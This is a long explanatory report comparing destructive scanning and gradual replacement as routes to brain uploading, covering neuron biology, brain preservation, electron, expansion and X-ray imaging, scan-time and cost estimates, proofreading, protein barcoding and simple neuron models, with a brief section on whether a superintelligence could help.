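# Gradual and Destructive Brain Uploading: What Each Requires and Whether a Superintelligence Could Do It

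## What uploading a brain means and how the two routes differ

Brain uploading, or mind uploading, is the hypothetical procedure of building a working computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to remember, think and behave as that person would. Nobody has done this for a human or any other animal. As of December 2025, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes the research, knew of no validated working model of any brain, even one with only a few hundred neurons.

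The two most discussed routes are destructive scanning and gradual replacement. In destructive scanning, technicians preserve a brain, take it apart, image the pieces and build a model of the brain from the images. In gradual replacement, the brain stays alive and working while surgeons or machines replace its parts, a few at a time, with artificial ones that do the same job, until none of the original is left.

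### What a brain contains

A neuron is a signalling cell that receives input on branching fibres and sends output down one long fibre, the axon. Most neurons in the human brain signal with spikes, electrical pulses about a thousandth of a second long that travel down the axon at full strength or not at all. Where the axon meets another neuron, it usually forms a synapse, a junction where the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes how strong they are. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, and they seem to store much of what a person has learned.

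According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), neurons in human patients usually fire only 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at rest, though some cortical neurons average 10 to 20 or more during a task.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse and change how whole groups of neurons respond. Some act slowly. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, signalling molecules called neuropeptides act over seconds to hours. A wiring diagram does not show these signals, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemicals involved.

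The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which takes up a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the total to a study of four male brains, from which the true average could be between 73 and 99 billion. The only other count Goriely found, of five elderly women, suggests between 61 and 73 billion. An error of that size would change the resources an upload needs but not the kind of work involved. The brain also has some 84 billion other cells, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Most are glia, which support and regulate neurons, and nobody yet knows how much of their activity a model must include.

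*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, puts the number of synapses in the brain at 170 trillion. That may well be low, because the best count found 164 trillion, give or take 17%, in the neocortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) alone, and estimates for the whole brain run from 100 to 1,000 trillion. A total of 170 trillion works out to roughly 2,000 synapses per neuron and, in an adult brain of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, 140 million per cubic millimetre. The brain runs on about 20 watts according to the Queensland Brain Institute, or 15 to 25 watts according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. The wattage matters mostly for gradual replacement, because artificial parts inside the skull add their own heat.

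### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an influential roadmap for the field, borrows the distinction between simulation and emulation from computing. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results.

They put this in symbols. Let a brain have the state x(t) at time t, and let I stand for its inputs and O for its outputs. One rule, f, moves the state forward, and another, g, turns the state into output:

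x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has a state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model that produces the right outputs only because of how G was chosen is not an emulation.

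A strict reading of the definition would probably exclude every brain. Even three neurons can form a chaotic circuit, in which a tiny initial error grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser test, which is that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. People stay themselves despite that noise, and a model that passed the test would behave in ways the original might have.

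Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up an answer, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it has no memory of it. A diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, and a great many different brains could have written the same pages. A more intelligent reader would not do much better, because the missing information is not in the diary.

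Both definitions require the model to match the brain's causes only at some chosen level of detail, and nobody proposes to track every atom. The hope is that the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that small-scale events affect the larger scale only through their aggregate effect. A computer is the standard example, since one can copy its logic exactly and ignore the currents in its transistors. A turbulent fluid has no such separation. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain does, and accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible otherwise. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced a sensory decision, so activity at that scale can matter.

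At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most attendees guessed that the level of detail needed to emulate a brain lies somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks ion channels and the concentrations of small molecules in each part of a cell. Two suspected that early emulations would have to model protein complexes as well.

If a cut-off exists, engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They need to know the parts, how the parts connect, and the update rules, which describe how a neuron or synapse changes given its current state and inputs. This is true both for a model built from images and for an artificial neuron in a living head.

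### Three kinds of uploading

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sketches three procedures.

Destructive uploading starts from a preserved brain, which never works again. Technicians go through it layer by layer, record where the neurons are and how they connect, and load the record into a computer model that includes an account of how neurons behave. Chalmers imagines a frozen brain, but laboratories that map brain tissue today usually fix it with chemicals instead. They cut the tissue into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph the sections with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Fixed tissue keeps, so the imaging can take years.

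Gradual uploading, in the version Chalmers considers the most widely discussed, relies on nanorobots, hypothetical machines about a micrometre across or smaller that can sense, compute and act inside tissue. A nanorobot attaches itself to a single neuron, maps its connections and learns to predict its behaviour. When the predictions are good enough, the nanorobot takes the neuron's place. It might leave the neuron's receptors and outputs where they are and send only the processing to an outside computer by radio. Then it moves on to the next neuron. The process might take hours or years, and the person could be awake for it, as in the operation that the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined in the 1980s.

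The remaining procedure, non-destructive scanning, would read out a living brain in enough detail to emulate it and leave it unharmed. Chalmers did not foresee such technology in the near future, and current methods still fall far short. According to the LessWrong memo, functional magnetic resonance imaging resolves details of about 100 micrometres, while telling synapses apart requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres, nearly 7,000 times finer. Two-photon microscopy, which uses laser light to make tissue glow, resolves details of about one micrometre but reaches only a millimetre deep.

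Non-destructive scanning is still relevant when comparing the other two methods, because gradual replacement scans each neuron non-destructively before replacing it. Chalmers notes that nanorobots able to learn a neuron well enough to replace it could also stop there and report what they have learned. Whatever makes living neurons hard to read is therefore an obstacle to gradual replacement too, unless a device beside the cell can avoid the limits that instruments face from outside the skull.

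Chalmers also mentions reconstructive uploading, which would rebuild a mind from records of a person's life. If the records are diaries and videos, the result is a simulation in the sense above.

### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possible achievements in a ladder.

| Level | What researchers would have |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines them. Nothing runs yet. |
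| 3 | A running model with activity typical of the species, such as waking or deep sleep |
| 4 | A generic human brain model, with the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | A model of one individual's brain, with most of that person's memories and skills |
| 6a–6c | A model that can fill the person's social role, has conscious experience, or is the same person |

Levels 4 and 5 are further apart than they look. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. A generic model might be very useful for medicine, but it would not be an upload of any particular person. Gradual replacement has no such intermediate stage, because an artificial neuron has to fit the particular neurons around it from the moment it takes over. A device with the settings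 of an average human neuron would be a fault in that person's brain.

Learning adds a further requirement. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) describes the goal as a copy of a single brain that can still learn and adapt as the original would. Most existing models leave out plasticity, and the LessWrong memo compares them to an artificial neural network with frozen weights. According to the memo, a frozen emulation of a person might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not for longer. A model with plasticity but slightly wrong update rules would fail more subtly. The memo compares it to someone who has been on a drug for years and is recognisably the same person, but with altered learning, emotional control and personality.

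That case shows a weakness in level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom count an individual emulation as successful if its activity is more like the original brain's than any other brain's. The drugged copy could well meet this criterion, but few people would accept it as an upload of themselves. A better standard would require the emulation to keep the person's memories and go on learning as that person would have.

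Scientists have not agreed on how closely an upload must match the original brain, according to Brown, whom MIT's McGovern Institute quotes on the subject. Zanichelli and colleagues call a brain model "whole" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. That threshold is sensible for comparing research on flies and mice, but a model of a human brain could meet it while missing 8.6 billion neurons, more than half the number in the entire cortex.

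Sandberg and Bostrom set level 6 aside because it is poorly understood and hard to test. Whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person are at least as much philosophical questions as engineering ones, though the question of identity has some bearing on which route a person would choose.

### Three meanings of "easier"

People who call one route easier than the other may mean different things by "easier", and a route can do well on one measure and badly on another.

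They may mean that destructive uploading needs fewer new technologies. Chalmers reports a wide belief that it will become feasible first. This is understandable, since laboratories already slice, image and trace the brains of small animals, while nobody has built a nanorobot that can learn how a living neuron behaves and then replace it. But needing fewer inventions doesn't necessarily make a route easier, because one invention can be harder to develop than five others.

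Calling one route easier may also mean that it takes less time and money per brain once the technology exists, which could be true even of a route that is hard to invent. The cost of a destructive scan grows with the volume of tissue and the fineness of the images, and using more microscopes shortens the scan. The cost of gradual replacement depends on making and placing billions of devices, and its pace depends on how many changes a working brain can take in a day.

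The last meaning is a lower risk of failing unnoticed. Suppose technicians scan a brain and learn afterwards that they should have recorded one more kind of molecule. They cannot scan it again, because the first scan destroyed it. If the missing molecule affects only slow changes in the synapses, the emulation might seem fine for weeks. In gradual replacement, the patient can report problems and the surgeons can stop halfway. But the patient could also miss a slow drift in mood or memory, particularly if the surgeons have already replaced the parts of the brain needed to notice it.

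### What the question assumes about superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research and engineering. When we ask whether one could upload a brain, we assume that it exists and is willing to help. How anyone would build it or ensure its goodwill is a separate problem.

The assumption is generous, but it does not cover everything. Schons doubts that AI will speed up every stage of brain emulation, because the core bottlenecks involve handling biological tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done. Schons had more ordinary AI progress in mind, and a superintelligence might find ways around some slow steps or replace some experiments with calculation. It could also plausibly supply missing knowledge or a good design by thinking. But however well it planned, it would still have to wait for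 experiments to finish, build enough machines and stay within physical limits.

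## How a preserved brain is cut up and imaged

Destructive scanning starts with preservation, because brain tissue begins to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply. Damage from preservation or any other early step may go unnoticed until someone cannot follow a neuron from one image to the next, and by then it may be too late to repair.

### Preserving the brain

Technicians can preserve a brain with chemicals or with cold. In chemical fixation, they pump aldehydes, such as formaldehyde, through the blood vessels. Aldehydes bind neighbouring proteins together and hold the tissue in place almost at once. In cryopreservation, technicians fill the brain with cryoprotectants, which work like antifreeze, and cool it until it turns solid without forming ice, a process called vitrification. This leaves the molecules chemically unaltered, which should make them easier to identify later,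 but the cryoprotectants draw water out of the brain and shrink it.

Greg Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine measured the damage in a 2026 preprint. They perfused rabbit brains with a cryoprotectant solution, then vitrified and rewarmed them. They saw no ice damage, but the brains had shrunk enough to distort and hide much of the anatomy. In samples of human cortex, the cells and synapses were dehydrated but mostly intact, and the cells regained their normal shape when the team partly diluted the solution. *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a review on LessWrong, notes that the human samples came from one 73-year-old cancer patient and that the team examined the rehydrated tissue only with a light microscope. Its resolution is too low to show whether the wiring is still traceable, meaning that every synapse can be followed back to the neurons it joins.

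Some function can also survive vitrification. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdas and colleagues (2026) got the mouse hippocampus, a region needed for memory, working again for a short time after vitrifying slices and whole brains. But a human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so the cryoprotectant and the cold take longer to reach its centre.

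Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation combines the two approaches. The aldehydes go in first and hold the brain's structure in place, which leaves time to add cryoprotectant slowly and avoid the dehydration that would crush the tissue. According to the 2024 review *Structural brain preservation*, it is the only technique that researchers have shown to preserve a mammal's connectome (the map of all its neurons and the synapses that join them) and that also has an accepted argument that the brain would keep for a century.

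The evidence comes largely from a $100,000 prize for preserving the connectome of a whole large mammal brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes the judging. Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who started the foundation, watched the winning entrant preserve a rabbit brain and a pig brain over three days, sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers and imaged them himself at 8 and 16 nanometres. He and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the images and awarded the prize. Nobody can image a whole pig brain at that resolution, so they checked randomly chosen samples and could have missed a small ruined region.

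With those animals, the pumps could take over directly from a beating heart, but the law does not allow this for people. In the United States, where the brain preservation company Nectome works, patients who choose an assisted death must take the drugs themselves, and preservation can begin only after a declaration of death. Nectome spent nine years adapting the method to that delay. Its founder reports in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026) that experiments on rats gave a window of about twelve minutes after the heart stops, provided that the animal had received a blood thinner beforehand. The company then preserved a pig after death, finishing the surgery in four and a half minutes. *Ultrastructural Preservation of a Whole Large Mammal Brain*, a 2026 preprint, presents the results, and the tissue appears traceable. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup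 Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) gives a slightly longer window, with clean tissue up to 14 minutes and cells breaking down at about 18.

Results in humans are much worse. The best-preserved whole human brain that Nectome's founder had seen came from a 46-year-old man with the motor neuron disease ALS, and the perfusion began about 90 minutes after his death. Some regions received no fixative, and Hayworth judged that even the well-perfused tissue was not traceable. In a 2026 case report, *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, pathologists removed a brain 20 hours after death and soaked it in fixative for two weeks. They could still see synapses, but the tissue around them was full of bubble-like holes. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* that imperfect preservation is also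 common in brain banks and can make electron microscope images too hard to interpret for some kinds of research.

All these human failures followed delays much longer than the pig's, so they are weak evidence about a human brain that gets fixative within ten minutes. The pig result is encouraging, but a pig's brain weighs only about 180 grams, and nobody has yet shown a whole human brain preserved well enough to trace. The delay results from the law, not the chemistry, so a volunteer who could legally have the procedure under anaesthesia would avoid the delay.

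Storage adds a smaller problem. Fixed brains keep their shape in fluid for decades but slowly lose some of the molecular features that antibodies recognise, which matters if the scan has to identify proteins. Cold storage should prevent this, but *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* reports that cryoprotectant takes about ten months to soak into a fixed human brain from outside, and that hurrying the process leads to ice damage.

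### Cutting, staining and swelling

Brain tissue is nearly transparent to an electron beam, so technicians first stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which collect in cell membranes and make them visible. In the interview *Shawn Mikula on Brain Preservation Protocols and Extensions*, the neuroscientist put the cost of osmium for a human brain at $36,000. That is trivial for such a project, but at the time nobody had shown that the stain could penetrate a large brain evenly without damaging it. A safer option is to cut the brain into slabs before staining it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, samples a millimetre thick have given reliable results, although cutting such slabs smoothly gets harder as brains get bigger.

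Each slab then needs much finer cutting for electron microscopy. Some laboratories slice it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and collect them on tape, grids or silicon wafers. They can image a section again if the first image is poor, but sections can tear, fold or get lost. Other laboratories leave the block in the microscope, photograph its surface, shave off a thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and photograph the new surface. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives very fine depth resolution, but it destroys each layer, so that layer can't be imaged again.

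Expansion microscopy avoids the need for such thin sections. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel related to the absorbent material in nappies, attach the tissue's molecules to the gel, loosen the proteins and add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue apart, ideally by the same factor in every direction, so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve details that were previously too small. One protocol starts with slices 50 to 70 micrometres thick and takes four or five days. A human brain about 167 millimetres long would yield some 2,800 of these slices. Expanding a 1.2-litre brain 16-fold in each direction would multiply its volume by 4,096, producing nearly five cubic metres of gel. If the gel swells unevenly, neurons are bent or torn where one piece should meet the next.

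X-rays pass through tissue several millimetres thick, so X-ray imaging requires the least cutting. For the 2026 study *Evolution of hierarchical phase-contrast tomography on the European Synchrotron beamlines*, researchers fixed an entire human brain, moved it through four alcohol baths for four days each and steadied it in a gel. The resulting images, which *The Extremely Brilliant Brain* also describes, are far too coarse to show synapses.

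### Electrons, light and X-rays

The gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across. Researchers who map connectomes therefore usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope resolves about 250 nanometres at best.

Electron microscopes easily reach the required detail, and nearly all existing connectomes come from them. The fastest split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. These machines cost up to $10 million each and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but they average 100 to 200 million once sample changes and downtime are included. Their greatest weakness is that their greyscale images show very little about which receptors a synapse has, although they do show its location and size.

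Light microscopes can show this using glowing antibodies that attach to chosen proteins. LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), a 2025 method from Tavakoli and colleagues, combines these labels with a stain for all proteins and expands the tissue about 16-fold. It resolves 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the tracing was about as accurate as with electron microscopy. In the same images, the team marked excitatory and inhibitory synapses and a protein of gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells, which electron microscopes often miss. LICONN's weak point is its speed of about 17 million voxels a second, though this was on a standard microscope not optimised for the task.

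X-ray imaging relies on synchrotrons, ring-shaped particle accelerators that produce very bright beams. The SYNAPSE collaboration has imaged one cubic millimetre per minute, but at a resolution of only 300 nanometres. Another group achieved a resolution better than 40 nanometres, enough to see single synapses, by freezing samples specially prepared to withstand the radiation. Nobody has combined that resolution with SYNAPSE's speed.

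| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | X-ray imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 10 nm or better sideways; depth depends on the cut | 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth | Under 40 nm in special samples; 300 nm at high speed |
| Speed of one instrument | 100–200 million voxels per second | 17 million voxels per second | 1 mm³ per minute at 300 nm |
| Molecular annotation | Very little | Several proteins at once, more with repeated staining | Very few distinct labels |
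| Typical sign of failure | Missing or folded sections | Distorted or unevenly stained gel | Radiation damage |

### How long a human brain would take

Published speeds allow a rough estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. This is a projection, as no one has scanned a whole mouse brain in such detail, but the arithmetic holds up. With 10-nanometre voxels, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of them, and at 200 million voxels a second the mouse brain takes:

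5 × 10¹⁷ voxels ÷ (2 × 10⁸ voxels per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 80 microscope-years

A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times larger:

80 × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

So finishing in ten years would take 19,000 of these microscopes. That figure is optimistic because it assumes 200 million voxels a second, the top of the realistic range. At 100 million, the number doubles. Other projections for the mouse brain are also higher. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report, which Schons cites, projected that 20 microscopes would need about five years, or 100 microscope-years. Elsewhere, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a five-year mouse scan would take 40 to 50 microscopes, which would put a human brain at 480,000 to 600,000 microscope-years.

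One LICONN experiment imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. A microscope running all year at that pace would image 1.35 cubic millimetres.

1,200,000 mm³ ÷ 1.35 mm³ per year ≈ 900,000 microscope-years

A faster light microscope called ExA-SPIM could cut the 900,000 microscope-years to roughly 16,000. It records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times LICONN's rate. Each microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, so buying enough to finish in one year would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion, excluding tissue preparation and staff.

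The last estimate is the least certain, because ExA-SPIM reached its speed at a resolution of 250 by 250 by 750 nanometres, and nobody has run it on tissue as swollen as LICONN's. Swelling also spreads the dye more thinly, so each voxel gives off less light and may need a longer exposure. Every extra round of staining means imaging the brain again, and five rounds would bring the total back up to 80,000 microscope-years.

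X-rays look better still if the images don't need to show synapses. At one cubic millimetre per minute, a single beamline could then scan a human brain in about 2.3 years. Swelling the tissue 11-fold in each dimension first would reveal much finer detail, but it would also multiply the volume by 1,331, so the scan would take about 3,000 beamline-years.

Storing the images would be expensive but probably not an obstacle. At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, a human brain produces about 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes. The web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives roughly half as much, which matches one byte per voxel. Existing software can compress electron microscope images up to 128-fold without spoiling later tracing, which would reduce 2.4 zettabytes to about 19 exabytes. A one-year greyscale scan would then produce about 5 terabits of compressed data a second, far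 below the 13,000 terabits a second that Google has demonstrated inside a data centre.

### Aligning, tracing and proofreading

Before software can trace a neuron from image to image, it has to align each image with its neighbours. In the best cases, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, alignment fails for only 0.06% of image pairs. An axon one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, so even at that rate it would cross about 30 misalignments, and many axons in a human brain are centimetres long.

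Neural networks then group the voxels into cells. They make split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join two neurons together. A split can cut a neuron off from thousands of its synapses, and a merge can add thousands from another cell. Proofreaders look for both kinds of error, and until recently proofreading cost far more than imaging. The Wellcome Trust report estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it would cost $7 billion to $21 billion.

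According to Schons, a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches, can take 40 hours. In a sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours. This estimate is probably too low, because the sample was a thin slab that contained only fragments of most of its neurons.

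Schons estimates that the cost per neuron has nevertheless fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, in 1986, to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. For rodents, proofreading alone still costs around $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the full cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

Software may well deliver most of that reduction. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, which joins neuron fragments and uses a second network to judge whether the result looks like a real neuron. It raised proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At this pace a mouse brain would take about 7 million hours and a human brain about 18 billion, so the human brain needs several more improvements of similar size. But this is a computing problem, and each corrected neuron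 can help train the next version of the software. Schons reports that many experts expect to solve proofreading soon.

Neurons can also be made easier to tell apart. In protein barcoding, harmless viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Two fragments with the same combination on either side of a torn section probably belong to the same cell. The research organisation E11 Bio has done this with 18 proteins in about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, matching fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. Automatic tracing was eight times as accurate as with a single colour.

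Barcodes do not have to be unique to be useful. Twenty-five proteins, each present or absent, give 2²⁵ or about 34 million combinations, far fewer than the number of human neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that in a brain of 80 billion neurons, about 10 million would share both a barcode and a synaptic connection, and their positions could help to separate them. Getting the barcode genes into the neurons is a harder problem. Neurons have to make the proteins while alive, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would need gene therapy in nearly every neuron before death. One of the better viruses for this, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

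### The largest maps so far

The gap between imaging and proofreading shows clearly in the maps that researchers have made.

| Tissue | Contents | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | About 300 neurons | About ten complete maps |
| Brain of an adult female fruit fly | About 140,000 neurons | Complete and proofread |
| Brain and nerve cord of an adult male fruit fly | The entire central nervous system | Complete and proofread |
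| Brain of a larval zebrafish | About 100,000 neurons | Imaging done several times, proofreading under way |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | About 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human temporal cortex, about 1 mm³ | About 16,000 cells, 150 million synapses | 104 cells proofread in the first release |

Researchers have already used the finished fly maps to build working models of some circuits. The human sample, which surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation, was less than a millionth of a brain, and its data took up 1.4 petabytes.

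Researchers are now working on larger pieces of mouse brain. A team from Harvard, Google and other institutions aims to map 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, and the Allen Institute has a project of up to the same size that crosses several brain regions. Either would cover 2 to 3% of the brain. The Harvard project seems to be continuing without US government support after funding priorities changed in 2025. The wider government programme aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. Schons is more optimistic and thinks expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could together map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. No one has yet combined all three at anything near that scale.

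### Which molecules sit where

A complete wiring map might still leave out something that an emulation needs. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion of his plan for uploading humans, the researcher known as davidad thinks the most likely obstacle is recording the proteins in neurons' membranes. He is about 70% confident that this will block the plan.

He argues that because people can react to things in a fraction of a second, individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so all other signaling must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. He concludes that the brain's fast processing depends on its membranes and synapses, and that a scan can leave out most of the rest of the cell.

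A membrane's shape is not enough to tell what it does. Proteins that span the membrane turn chemical signals into electrical ones, shape the spikes and release the next chemical signal. They differ in how fast they act and which ions they respond to, and davidad expects at least dozens of kinds to matter. A scan would then have to measure the density of each kind across every neuron's membrane. This requires another sort of barcode, which labels types of protein rather than individual cells.

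davidad proposes two ways to barcode proteins. In serial barcoding, technicians stain a few proteins, take images, wash out the stain and repeat with others. Kang and colleagues have identified more than 20 proteins this way in one mouse specimen, with images from different rounds aligned to within 25 to 39 nanometres. It is unknown whether the gel for a whole brain could survive dozens of washes. In parallel barcoding, chemists would join several dyes into a single molecule with a recognisable pattern of colours, so that one round could label many proteins. davidad says that chemistry is his weak point and that he doesn't know how plausible this is.

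The main question is whether a neuron's proteins can be inferred from its shape. Seung has suggested that the brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, each recognisable from its shape alone. davidad doubts that knowing the type is enough, because learning changes the density of receptors at individual synapses, so two neurons of the same type may differ. But if the size of a synapse predicted its receptor density well enough, researchers could measure proteins in samples from each brain area, learn the relationship and scan the rest with X-rays. LICONN offers some support for this. Its developers trained software to predict the positions of several synaptic proteins from structure alone, with high accuracy. But those proteins mainly mark where a synapse is and whether it excites or inhibits, which is easier to infer than the number of each kind of receptor.

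davidad estimates that imaging a human brain with expansion microscopy would take 600,000 light microscopes ten years, with the instruments costing $120 billion. For X-ray imaging, he estimates 300 beamlines and $3 billion. His figure for light microscopes now looks too high, because it assumes that each one images about 7.5 cubic micrometres of tissue per second, measured before expansion, and LICONN's first run managed about 43. His X-ray estimate assumes that imaging becomes ten times faster, reaching one cubic millimetre per minute, a speed SYNAPSE had already reported when he made the estimate.

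Others in the discussion saw different risks. Glia might matter, and davidad gives about a 30% chance that they will be a blocker. One participant worried more that researchers would fail to build a loop in which they scan living tissue, simulate it, find where the two differ and work out what they had missed. A commenter objected to the argument from speed itself, because most of the thinking people care about takes minutes rather than fractions of a second. Over minutes, synapses can change through the slower chemistry that the argument leaves out.

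## How a wiring map becomes a working model of a brain

Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has yet turned it into a model that does everything the worm does. The map shows which of the 300 or so neurons connect to which, but not how strongly a neuron reacts to an input, how long the reaction lasts, or how the connections change when the worm learns.

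Modellers can try to find the missing values by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until its activity matches. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, half of the worm's neurons and 1% of a mouse's, usually too slowly to detect single spikes. Even a complete recording might not be enough to determine the values, because different combinations can produce the same activity. To tell these combinations apart, researchers have to interfere with the neurons' activity, for example with optogenetics, which uses genetic engineering to make chosen neurons respond to light.

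A preserved brain has no activity to record, so an emulation built from one has to rely on values inferred from its structure or on recordings made before death. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend measuring both structure and activity in the same small animals, learning how one predicts the other, and then applying what is learned to larger brains. Data sets that contain both for a single individual are still extremely rare.

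### A neuron as an equation

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest descriptions of a spiking neuron. Inputs push the neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for the fruit fly:

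dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the combined input from other neurons. The constant T, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage responds, and τ, 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. When another neuron fires, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

w = (number of synapses between the two) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

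The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. The receiving neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then drops back to −52 and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. Because the input fades faster than the voltage responds, a single excitatory synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts. About 160 excitatory synapses must therefore act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

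This model treats the whole neuron as a point. Hodgkin–Huxley models add the ion channels, the pores in the membrane that open and close as the voltage changes, so the equations produce the spike without an imposed threshold. Multi-compartment models also divide the neuron's branches into segments, each with its own voltage, so two inputs on the same branch can have a different effect from two inputs on separate branches. These models can take about 100 times as much computing, and the modeller needs to know the density of each kind of channel along every branch, which electron microscope images don't show. Nobody knows yet which level of detail is enough.

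### From milliseconds to weeks

| Timescale | What happens | How well researchers understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Spikes, fast synapses, gap junctions | Well-tested equations, but few measured values for individual cells |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use | Good standard models |
| Seconds to hours | Neuromodulators change how whole circuits respond | Sensors for only a few of the hundreds of chemicals |
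| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength for the long term | Rules that fit laboratory experiments |
| Hours to days | Neurons and glia switch genes on and off | Isolated examples |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | Little data from living brains |

The fastest processes depend on the sign of each synapse (whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron) and its strength. The sign depends on the chemical the synapse releases and the receptors that detect it. Software can predict the chemical from electron microscope images of fly synapses, but the same chemical can excite one neuron and inhibit another. Modellers usually estimate strength from the number or size of the synapses. Gap junctions are harder to include because they are only about 2 nanometres wide and most maps miss many of them.

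Short-term plasticity is easier to model. A synapse has a limited stock of neurotransmitter ready for release, and rapid firing uses it up. Each spike also briefly raises the share of the stock that the next spike will release. A model can capture both effects fairly well with two variables per synapse.

Neuromodulators are a much bigger gap. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's head neurons one by one and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the wiring, partly because some travelled as chemicals outside the synapses. Many receptors for such chemicals also set off chain reactions inside the cell, which can change its excitability, learning or gene activity for hours.

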